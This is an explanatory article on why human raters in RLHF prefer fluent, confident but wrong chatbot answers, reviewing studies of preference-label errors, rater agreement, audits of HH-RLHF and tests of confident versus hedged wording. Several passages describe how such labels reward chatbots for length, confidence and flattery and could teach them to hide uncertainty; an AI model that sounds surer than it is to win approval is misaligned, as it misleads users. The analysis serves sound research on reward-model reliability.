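# Why human raters prefer fluent but wrong chatbot answers

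## What is a preference label, and when is it an error?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is useful because most people can recognise a good answer, but nobody can write down a complete rule for one. However, people sometimes choose a wrong answer that is confident, long, neatly laid out or flattering, and training then rewards the chatbot for those traits. Before asking how often this happens, we need to know what the person was recording and by what standard the choice was a mistake.

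A preference label is a record that a rater judged one answer better than another answer to the same prompt. A rater is anyone who supplies these labels, such as a contractor, a specialist, or a website visitor who clicks a button.

### From prompt to training

In an invented example, a developer gives a chatbot the prompt "Which planet in the solar system is the hottest?" and draws two different answers, which is possible because the chatbot picks its words partly by chance. Answer A is "Venus. Its thick atmosphere traps heat." Answer B has four paragraphs under bold headings. It names Mercury, explains that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, gives a daytime temperature of about 430°C and offers to compare the other planets. Nearly everything in B is true, but its answer to the question is wrong, because the surface of Venus is about 465°C. A rater reads both answers and selects B.

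The stored record holds the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater clicked. Datasets often include a timestamp and sometimes a rater identifier, but they usually lack any direct measure of the rater's workload or state of mind (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). Someone reading the record later cannot tell whether the rater believed Mercury was the right answer, liked the headings or hit the wrong button.

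Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process around this click into four steps. First, raters compare answers. Second, where several raters judged the same answers, the developer merges their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that scores any answer and is meant to match what raters would think of it. Fourth, the chatbot goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting version.

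The link between clicks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a simpler version, in which each item has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Setting p = exp(r) for each item gives the formula above. Suppose the reward model scores the Venus answer at 2 and the Mercury answer at 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that raters will choose Venus with probability 1/1.37, or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

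Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the opposite outcome. The click on Mercury therefore has a weight of 0.73, where a click on Venus would have had a weight of only 0.27. Surprising labels change the scores more than expected ones do, whether the rater was shrewd or careless. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the resulting model approximates human preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes.

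Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, while again limiting how far the chatbot moves from its starting version. This makes Coyne's third and fourth steps unnecessary, but it doesn't correct bad labels, which now affect the chatbot without passing through a reward model.

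### Who the raters are

Paid raters usually judge prompts that somebody else wrote, following the company's instructions, and companies differ widely in how they choose and instruct raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, to their own preferences. Coyne reports that OpenAI screened applicants partly by agreement with the researchers' judgements, with a soft cut-off at 75 percent. In the same year, Anthropic's team mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

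The rating task varies too, even between datasets that look alike. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. In MultiPref, four raters compare each pair of answers directly and may declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5, and the researchers derive a preference by subtracting one answer's score from the other's.

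On public voting sites, raters write their own prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which a visitor types any question, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes there. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar site run by the French government, also called compar:IA, had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 from visitors who need no account and are not paid. Visitors to these sites know what they wanted to find out, whereas a contractor rating someone else's prompt has to guess. But someone who asks which planet is hottest may well not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge whether the reply is correct.

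Thumbs-up buttons in chat products are the cheapest source of labels. The user reacts to a single answer without comparing it to another, so the click is strictly a rating, and a developer can train a reward model on such ratings without any pairs. *CleanRM* (2026) describes the errors in this data with two probabilities, the chance that a good answer gets a negative reaction and the chance that a bad one gets a positive reaction, and lets both depend on the prompt and answer. The Mercury essay is surely more likely to get a mistaken thumbs-up than a page of gibberish.

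### Error by what standard?

A preference error is a label that favours the answer that is worse by a stated standard, such as checked accuracy or measured usefulness. To find one, a researcher needs a reference label, which is a judgement treated as correct because it comes from experts or careful checking, or because one answer was deliberately made worse. An error rate means very little unless the standard is given with it.

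If the question was "Which answer is true?", Venus is the correct choice and the click on Mercury is a preference error, which anyone with an astronomy table can confirm. If the question was "Which would you rather receive?", it is less clear whether the click is an error. A rater who knows no astronomy may sincerely want the longer reply, but would most likely switch if told that Mercury is wrong. The label then accurately records what the rater wanted at that moment but is a mistaken guide to what would have served them. If the question was "Which is better written?", an astronomer could pick Mercury without making an error.

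Coyne argues that the wording of the question changes the rater's task. Raters asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" answer from their own knowledge, while raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" have to guess what their employer wants. OpenAI's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne complains that nobody reading this could tell whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the words, or the community's. He would collect a separate judgement on each quality, because a drug dosage is correct or incorrect whatever anybody thinks, while whether a chatbot should sound excited is not a matter of fact.

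Much of what looks like error is therefore valid disagreement. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, call it human variation when two people label the same item differently for valid reasons, and an error when someone gives a label for an invalid reason. Their raters labeled whether one sentence follows from another, explained every label, and later judged whether each explanation was valid. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, apply the distinction to chatbot answers. In one of their examples, a request for five blue cocktail recipes, one rater liked the reply that went straight to the ingredients and another liked the one with a friendly introduction, and neither made an error. Xu and colleagues concede that it is still hard to tell variation from error reliably.

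Ambiguous prompts produce honest splits as well. Zhang and colleagues give the instruction "Pretend you are a postgresql server", PostgreSQL being a database program. One answer describes itself in the first person as a robust, scalable server, and the other prints a command prompt and waits. Both readings are fair. The team found substantial disagreement on about 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, and then read samples of these to see why. Length played a part in 38 and 44 percent of the sampled cases, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth. Factual or other errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, figured in 14 and 24 percent. (One pair can have several causes.)

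These figures are good evidence that most disagreement doesn't come from carelessness. They are much weaker evidence that mistakes are rare, because the team looked only at pairs on which raters split. If all four raters wrongly choose the Mercury answer, the dataset records perfect agreement.

In some pairs, both answers are bad. If the second answer had said Jupiter, a rater forced to choose would still have produced a label. The Bradley-Terry formula would have treated it like any other label, raising the winner's score relative to the loser's without recording that both were wrong. Chatbot Arena offers a "both are bad" button for this reason, next to one for ties. A label can also fail to reflect any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found one rater who scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply,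 at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which makes it hard to say which score was the mistake.

### Random and systematic error

Some plainly wrong preference labels do far more damage than others. Measurement science has long distinguished random error from systematic error. In the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), random error varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and its average over endless repetitions is generally assumed to be zero. NIST, the US standards institute, defines systematic error as the difference that would remain between the average and the true value after all those repetitions. In preference labels, random errors are unrelated to any feature of the answers, while a systematic error shifts labels in the same direction whenever some feature, such as length or confidence, is present.

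In the planets example, suppose attentive raters would choose Venus 73 percent of the time, but a fifth of all clicks go to the wrong button by accident. Venus's share becomes 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64 percent. Venus still leads, so a reward model trained on enough labels will score it higher. If instead nobody misclicks, but headings and length add 1.5 to the appeal of the Mercury answer, the gap of 1 in favour of Venus becomes a gap of 0.5 against it, and the formula gives Venus only 38 percent. Ten more labels might favour Venus by chance, but with a million more, the measured preference for Mercury would only become more precise.

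Accidental flips don't fully average out when the labels are simple choices. They pull every percentage toward 50, but they don't change which answer leads as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. The models scored 80 percent with a quarter of the labels random, 72 percent with three quarters random, and 53 percent, close to guessing, with all of them random. Flips also weaken the signal. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the score gap between chosen and rejected answers.

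In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated a labelling job in which they knew the true labels, corrupted the labels in two ways, and trained a small neural network on the result. When the simulated labellers erred at random, the network reproduced few of the errors, and its predictions matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. When the labellers overused one favourite label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing the network on labels from the same source would then have overstated its accuracy, because the test labels had the same bias. When the underlying pattern was weak, this could happen even with agreement between labellers above 0.8 on the usual scale, which the field then regarded as a sign of good quality.

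Systematic labelling errors can come from the item being labelled as well as from the rater, so a company can't remove them all by dismissing a few bad raters. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into parts that come from the item, the rater's lasting habits, and passing lapses such as fatigue. Lapses behave mostly like random error. Habits can offset each other in a mixed pool of raters, if they differ. Error from the item is harder to deal with because an item, such as a polished false answer, can mislead careful raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point using the Bradley-Terry model. Influences that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if every rater works alone. They present this as a hypothesis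 about stressed raters, without data, but the algebra holds whatever causes the shift.

### Tendencies or mistakes?

Termignon and colleagues, the team behind compar:IA, list several things that may sway raters: length, confidence, emojis, agreement with the user, and an opening that affects how raters judge the rest of the answer. In their view, much of this influence comes from how people ordinarily judge things and not from mistakes in labelling, so a site can't easily remove it while collecting votes.

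They are probably right about causes, since a voter who prefers a well-organised answer has not misread the instructions. But the answers in their example contain information of similar quality, so style only breaks a tie, which most people would call taste. In the Venus and Mercury example, the same tendency leads the voter to pick the false answer. The resulting label comes from a tendency, but it is also a preference error if accuracy is the standard. The team also describes voters who skim and go by length or tone as a source of "noise". That seems too mild, because going by length favours long answers every time.

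If the team is right, several common remedies would be much less effective. Clearer guidelines and stricter screening reduce careless voting, but these voters are not careless. New raters would have the same tendencies, and more votes would only measure those tendencies more precisely. Correction would have to come after the votes are collected, which is why the team publishes them for others to analyse. One method is style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates preferences as if both answers had the same length and formatting. Votes alone can't show how much of the public's liking for headings is a legitimate wish, so whoever makes the adjustment must still decide how much of it to keep.

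The claim that little can be done during collection is the weaker half of the team's position, and they offer no experiment to support it. Visitors to compar:IA say which response they prefer. If the site instead asked which response was true and gave them a way to check, it would collect different labels from the same people. Xu and colleagues note that side-by-side comparison tends to favour assertive answers, so the format, which a developer can change, may be partly responsible for the preference.

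## How often do raters choose the worse answer?

Researchers have put the share of bad preference labels anywhere from about a fifth to more than half, mostly because they counted different things. Some measured how often two people chose differently, some how often one person changed their mind, and some how often people chose an answer with a known mistake in it. Only the last measures preference errors directly, though writers often quote all three as error rates.

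### Agreement between raters

In the best-known measurement, Anthropic researchers agreed with crowdworkers about which of two chatbot replies was better about 63 percent of the time. The crowdworkers' choices came from HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness labels that many later projects have reused. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. The researchers had vetted the workers by how well they wrote, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. To measure agreement, the researchers labelled about 320 pairs themselves, and they called the result poor compared with similar projects. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on it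 than on the full test set.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63 percent sounds close to hopeless, but it is less bad than it sounds. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, that both people are right with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For an agreement of 0.63, p is about 0.755, so each person is wrong on about one pair in four. Both are right on 57 percent of pairs and both are wrong on 6 percent. If the researchers were better judges than the workers, the workers must have been wrong on more than one pair in four. The workers would have been right about 66 percent of the time if the researchers were right 90 percent of the time, and 63 percent if the researchers were always right.

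All of this assumes that raters make mistakes independently, because the formula counts a shared mistake as a sign of accuracy. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs the worse answer fools every rater, while mistakes on the other pairs are independent. Agreement of 63 percent then means that each rater is right on 64 percent of the other pairs and on only 51 percent of all pairs. So the same 63 percent could come from raters who are right three times in four or from raters who barely do better than chance.

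Unless we assume that raters make errors independently, their disagreements give us only a minimum error rate. When two raters disagree about a pair that has a better answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 37 percent of such pairs, their average error rate is therefore at least 18.5 percent. Pairs that both raters got wrong would raise it further, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many there are. Even this minimum doesn't hold where raters disagree about taste, as they often did in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, because neither rater is wrong.

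There is some direct evidence that Anthropic's workers shared a blind spot. The team told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. When the team vetted the workers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80 percent of the data, so a few people's habits had a large influence on it. Some of the workers' error was probably random, though. The largest reward model trained on their labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers themselves did, as one would expect if some mistakes averaged out in training.

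Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 69 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67 percent of the time on which was safer, but only 62 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference. Under the formula, the figures for helpfulness and overall preference would imply accuracies of 81 and 74 percent. The workers probably didn't know less when they gave an overall preference. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal is safer, but a detailed answer is more "helpful" in the narrow sense of following the request, so two careful raters who weigh these qualities differently can disagree without either making a mistake.

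### The same rater, three days later

When the same person judges a pair of replies twice, differences between people can't explain a change in preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of them, or 68 percent.

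Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. When they had first called a reply "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent). When they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (59 percent). The researchers thought the weak preferences too unstable to test models on and kept only the strong ones.

People's taste in chatbot replies rarely changes much in three days, so a good part of this disagreement looks like random error. If each participant had a settled favourite in every pair and clicked on it with the same probability each time, the agreement formula would put that probability at 80 percent, meaning that about one click in five would go against the participant's own preference. This estimate is rough, because with 75 comparisons the margin of error is at least ten points either way, and a participant who answered "about the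 same" the second time would count as having changed their preference. But the team had picked pairs whose replies differed substantially.

The result makes Anthropic's 63 percent less surprising. If people match their own earlier choices only about two thirds of the time, they are unlikely to match a stranger's much more often. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and because Anthropic had already dropped every label where the worker reported the weakest preference. That should have made its remaining labels more consistent than those in the repeat test.

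Repeat tests cannot detect systematic error. A rater who wrongly believes that Mercury is the hottest planet will choose the Mercury answer both times and score 100 percent for consistency.

### Tests with a known answer

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested raters on pairs of answers to 100 factual prompts. A small OpenAI model wrote both answers to each prompt, mostly in about five sentences. The researchers then put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one of the answers, trying not to change its style. They corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other answer. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in one answer and nine in the other.

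Three raters without special expertise compared all the pairs. They called a tie 18 percent of the time and matched the reference label in 76.8 percent of the remaining comparisons. Overall, they were right about 63 percent of the time, wrong 19 percent and undecided 18 percent. (The resemblance to Anthropic's 63 percent is a coincidence.) If the raters had been forced to choose and had guessed on their ties, 28 percent of the labels would have been wrong, even though their judgement would have been no worse.

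This is probably the cleanest measure of how often ordinary raters miss factual errors, but the pairs were unusual. Both answers came from the same model and read much alike, so the false one had no built-in advantage in confidence, length or layout. Most of the raters' mistakes presumably came from missing a wrong detail. On real data, raters could do worse, because the wrong answer may also be more polished, or better, because many chatbot mistakes are easier to spot than an extra storey on a tower. The reference labels may also contain a few errors, because the team corrected only the mistakes it happened to notice in the answers that were supposed to be error-free. The team also built a fact-checking AI judge, which matched the labels about 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than the human raters did.

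A much smaller test gives a similar result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people each judged 12 pairs of answers with the relevant source material in front of them. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons ties. In 41 of the other 57, or 72 percent, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 59 to 82 percent. A language model assigned the scores, and the researchers were using the people to check the model, so where the two disagreed, either could have been wrong.

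Bai and colleagues mention a similar figure from another research group, which found that people score 75 percent on average on a set of test pairs that Anthropic built around helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reference labels for these pairs involve more judgement. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other explains the Electoral College at some length but says it has 270 electors, when it has 538. The reference label favours the reply that admits ignorance. That is correct if honesty is the standard, but a rater who learned something from the flawed explanation might disagree and would be counted as mistaken.

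### Audits of existing labels

Purpose-built tests don't show how many of the labels that developers train on are wrong. To find out, people have to judge the existing pairs again. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* with 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. Three members of their lab who knew the dataset well relabelled the pairs by majority vote, with four options: the chosen answer was better, the rejected answer was better, both were good, or both were bad.

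They overturned the original label on 25 percent of the pairs, preferring the rejected answer, and called both answers bad on another 25 percent. All three gave different verdicts on fewer than 5 percent. "Chosen is better" and "both are good" therefore make up at most half of the pairs, so when the three did pick a winner, they picked the rejected answer at least a third of the time.

Some of these reversals may not be preference errors. The three annotators agreed with one another only moderately (0.46 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They also answered a different question from the original raters. For the harmlessness data, Anthropic had asked its workers to pick the more harmful reply, while Yeh and colleagues asked which reply was better and let each annotator decide how to balance helpfulness against harm. A worker who correctly identified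 the more harmful reply could therefore still have their choice reversed in the audit.

The team then read the doubtful pairs and the annotators' notes, and sorted the causes of unreliability into six groups. For each group, the table gives an example, the group's share of the pairs the annotators disagreed on, and its share of the pairs where they called both answers bad.

| Source of unreliability | Example from the dataset | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
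|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake by the rater | A user wants more ideas for dates. The chosen reply offers to invent a board game; the rejected one suggests dancing or a hike. | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question or missing context | A visitor to San Diego gets Legoland and the zoo from one reply, shops and craft beer from the other. | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A user wants software that reads books aloud. One reply asks about budget and format; the other names a program at once. | 29% | 25% |
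| Different thresholds | Two weak replies to someone who wants to meet people in a new city. A strict rater calls both useless; a lenient one finds one slightly better. | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | Both replies help a user plan to rob a neighbour's house. | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | Both replies miss the point of the joke about why six was afraid of seven. | 4% | 36% |

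Plain mistakes account for only 2 percent of the low-agreement pairs, but the breakdown has no column for the quarter of the sample on which the annotators preferred the rejected answer, where one would expect most of the plain mistakes to be. Yeh and colleagues also point to work that uses several reward models to flag likely mistakes, though these flags are only predictions that a label is wrong. The "both are bad" pairs are a separate problem, because a rater who had to pick one of two burglary plans cannot have overlooked a better answer.

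Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, report a more alarming number for the same dataset. They used GPT-4o to find the maths questions in HH-RLHF, checked the chosen answers to 50 of them picked at random, and found that over 40 percent were inaccurate. They treat this as a sign of widespread annotation error, but they didn't count how often the rejected answer was better. One of their examples is a clear preference error, in which a user asked for the square root of 9 and the rater chose 3.16 over 3. In another, a user asked for the solution to 23z + 3 = 10, which is 7/23, or about 0.3. The chosen reply gave 0.7 and the rejected one gave about 2.6, so both were wrong and the rater picked the closer one. The 40 percent is therefore partly a measure of how bad the chatbots of the time were at arithmetic, and it covers only maths questions.

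In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked 50 conversations from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated them. They spent up to 30 minutes on each factual claim. Most of the conversations concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions, which can't easily be judged on accuracy. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two instances the user picked the option with the most mistakes. These results don't show how often raters choose the worse answer, because the paper doesn't report how often a user had a more accurate option to pick.

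When PRISM participants described in their own words how an AI should behave, 49 percent asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else. But what they knew and believed made a large difference to how they judged answers. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and took the correct replies for propaganda. The second user's ratings might favor less accurate answers, and taking more care would not change that.

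The highest figure is also the least trustworthy. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, and disagreed with 52 percent of them. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how the reviewers checked the facts. It also sells labelling services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid public votes are bad. Some of the votes are plainly bad, though. In one of the company's examples, the winning answer gave a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, when their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

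It also leaves out how it treated ties, so the 52 percent is nearly impossible to interpret. If every vote and every review named a winner, the public did slightly worse than chance. If the reviewers could call a tie or reject both answers, as LMArena's voters can, many of the disagreements may have been over answers of similar quality.

### Why there is no single error rate

The better evidence suggests that when two answers are fairly hard to tell apart, raters choose the worse one between a fifth and a third of the time. The low figure comes from the planted-error test, with every tie counted as harmless. The high figure comes from the HH-RLHF audit, includes only pairs in which the auditors saw a winner, and is accurate only if the auditors were right. These studies are small and use different standards, so the range is a rough guide rather than a confidence interval.

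More studies of this kind would not narrow the error rate to one number, because it depends on the pairs of answers as much as on the raters. In the planets example, the better answer led by 1 point, and 27 percent of the clicks went to the worse one. For the same raters working with the same care, the same Bradley-Terry formula would give about 5 percent with a lead of 3 points and 45 percent with a lead of 0.2.

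A developer will therefore collect more errors by drawing both answers from the same strong model than by comparing a strong model with a weak one. Bai and colleagues saw something like this in their reward models, which predicted the workers' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. They expected the best answers to become harder to identify as quality improved. If so, error rates could rise as chatbots get better, even if raters don't get worse. Picking the slightly worse of two good answers does little harm, so a high rate of such errors would be less worrying than a much lower rate of errors about drug dosages.

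An error rate also doesn't show how much of the error is systematic, and none of the studies above can show that either. Findeis and colleagues deliberately kept the two answers similar in style, and the audits did not report whether the wrongly chosen answers were more confident or longer. To find out, experimenters have to change how an answer sounds while keeping its facts the same.

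## Does confident wording make false answers look true?

Confident wording does make false answers harder to catch, but much of the effect seems to come from how people treat doubt. When a rater prefers a confident answer to a hedged one, which signals doubt with words such as "I think" or "perhaps", the rater may have rewarded the confidence or punished the doubt. The label is the same in both cases, but the effect on training is different. Rewarding confidence would teach a chatbot to sound more certain, while punishing doubt would only teach it to stop admitting when it is unsure.

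### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, knew of no earlier work on whether tone biases the people who evaluate chatbots. They started more broadly, by asking which kinds of error lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do things. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

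The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each kind of error lowers the overall score when the others stay the same. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. Inconsistency means misstating something in the prompt, as when a summary changes a figure from the article. Crowdworkers marked refusals in at most 3 percent of the texts from each source and factual errors in 4 to 8 percent, so frequency doesn't explain why refusals had the larger effect.

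The scorers may have given factual errors little weight because they noticed false statements and forgave them, or because they never noticed them. The second reason probably explains more of it. The people marking errors had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the scorers did not. When the error-markers also gave overall scores, their scores matched the marked errors more closely than the scorers' did in almost every category. This may partly be because people keep their own judgments consistent, but it suggests that looking for errors changes what a person thinks of the whole answer.

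Even people who were looking for factual errors had trouble judging them separately from an answer's other faults. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97 percent of the time, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. An answer to the wrong question can still be accurate, and the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the specific judgements. If so, collecting a separate verdict on each quality, as Coyne recommends, would help less than one might hope, because a verdict on accuracy would still partly reflect the rater's general opinion of the answer.

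### Cautious and authoritative answers

For their second study, the team varied the tone by adding instructions that raters couldn't see. They told the model to answer in one of four styles: "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", authoritatively and persuasively as if it knew the topic well, in very simple language, or in very complex language. Including a baseline with no added instruction, this produced 1,500 answers, about 300 in each style.

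Changing the tone could also change the facts, so the authors checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the authors found each kind of error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
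| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The authors found factual errors about twice as often in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. If the authors' counts were right, crowdworkers marked more than half the true number of errors in cautious answers, a fifth in ordinary answers and less than a tenth in authoritative ones. Complex language didn't have the same effect on judgements of fact. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

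These gaps are less precise than they look. The authors' sample works out at about 60 answers per style, and their percentages are consistent with 6 factual errors among 48 cautious answers and 14 among 57 authoritative ones, so each figure has a margin of error of around ten points either way. The authors also knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise the styles as they read. They describe their labels as a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased.

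The crowdworkers' low counts also make individual readers seem easier to fool than they were. About four people checked each answer, and the team recorded the majority verdict, so an error that only one of them caught would not have been counted.

Besides differing in tone, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, and removing those refusals left a selected group of answers. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. Today's models make fewer simple mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the gap could now be smaller or larger.

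### The same answer with a different signal

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, avoided the problem of changing facts by writing the answers in advance. They showed 5,151 American users of generative AI one screenshot each of a chatbot explaining how to care for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or giving the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Each answer had a correct and an incorrect version. The incorrect drug answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day when the correct dose was 100 mg.

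About four in five participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned at random. The signal was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree". On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings as much as whether the answer was correct.

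Both differences are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The result therefore suggests mainly that these readers had trouble judging whether the answers were right. They rated an answer with an overdose and one with a failed physics calculation well above the middle of the scale. The gap between high and low confidence was about as large for false answers as for true ones, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on the format or the topic. Because they compared high confidence with low, the result can't show whether high confidence raised the ratings or low confidence lowered them.

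The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right. Trust fell further when the chatbot had signalled high confidence, and people judged confident mistakes especially harshly. People who supply preference labels usually aren't told whether an answer was right, so their labels record opinions formed without that feedback.

### Does confidence make an answer seem good, or the reverse?

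In Hosking and colleagues' second study, another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. Their ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. For complexity, the correlation was 0.53. The authors point out that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises the quality scores, since people may also find an answer more assertive when they already think it is good.

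The wording of the question makes this more likely, because the instructions asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and good answers are generally more persuasive than bad ones. Some newer evidence also suggests that answers can seem more confident because they look right. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Two leading models had written the answers to be similar in topic and format. Participants estimated the AI's confidence to be about 9.5 points higher out of 100 when its answer was true. Nobody had told the models to sound surer in the true answers, so people may have inferred some of the confidence from how right the answer looked.

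The 0.68 is therefore a poor measure of how much confident wording raises quality scores. The comparison between styles is better evidence because the researchers changed the tone themselves. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest.

### Plain statements already sound sure

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how confident or doubtful wording affects whether people rely on an answer when they have only the wording to judge it by. They showed 25 participants questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the first few words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. The reply might begin "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's", or make a plain statement such as "The answer is". Without seeing the answer, participants had to say whether they would rely on it or look it up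 later.

They relied on emphatic openings 89 percent of the time, plain ones 86 percent and hedged ones just under 10 percent. Adding "I'm certain" made almost no difference because they already took plain statements as confident. In the planets example, "Mercury" would mislead nearly as many people as "I'm absolutely sure it's Mercury".

Most of the hedges expressed strong doubt, which lowered the overall figure for hedges. Participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for "I think it's" and 64 percent for "I'm fairly certain it's." People disagreed most about the meaning of phrases that expressed a middling level of confidence.

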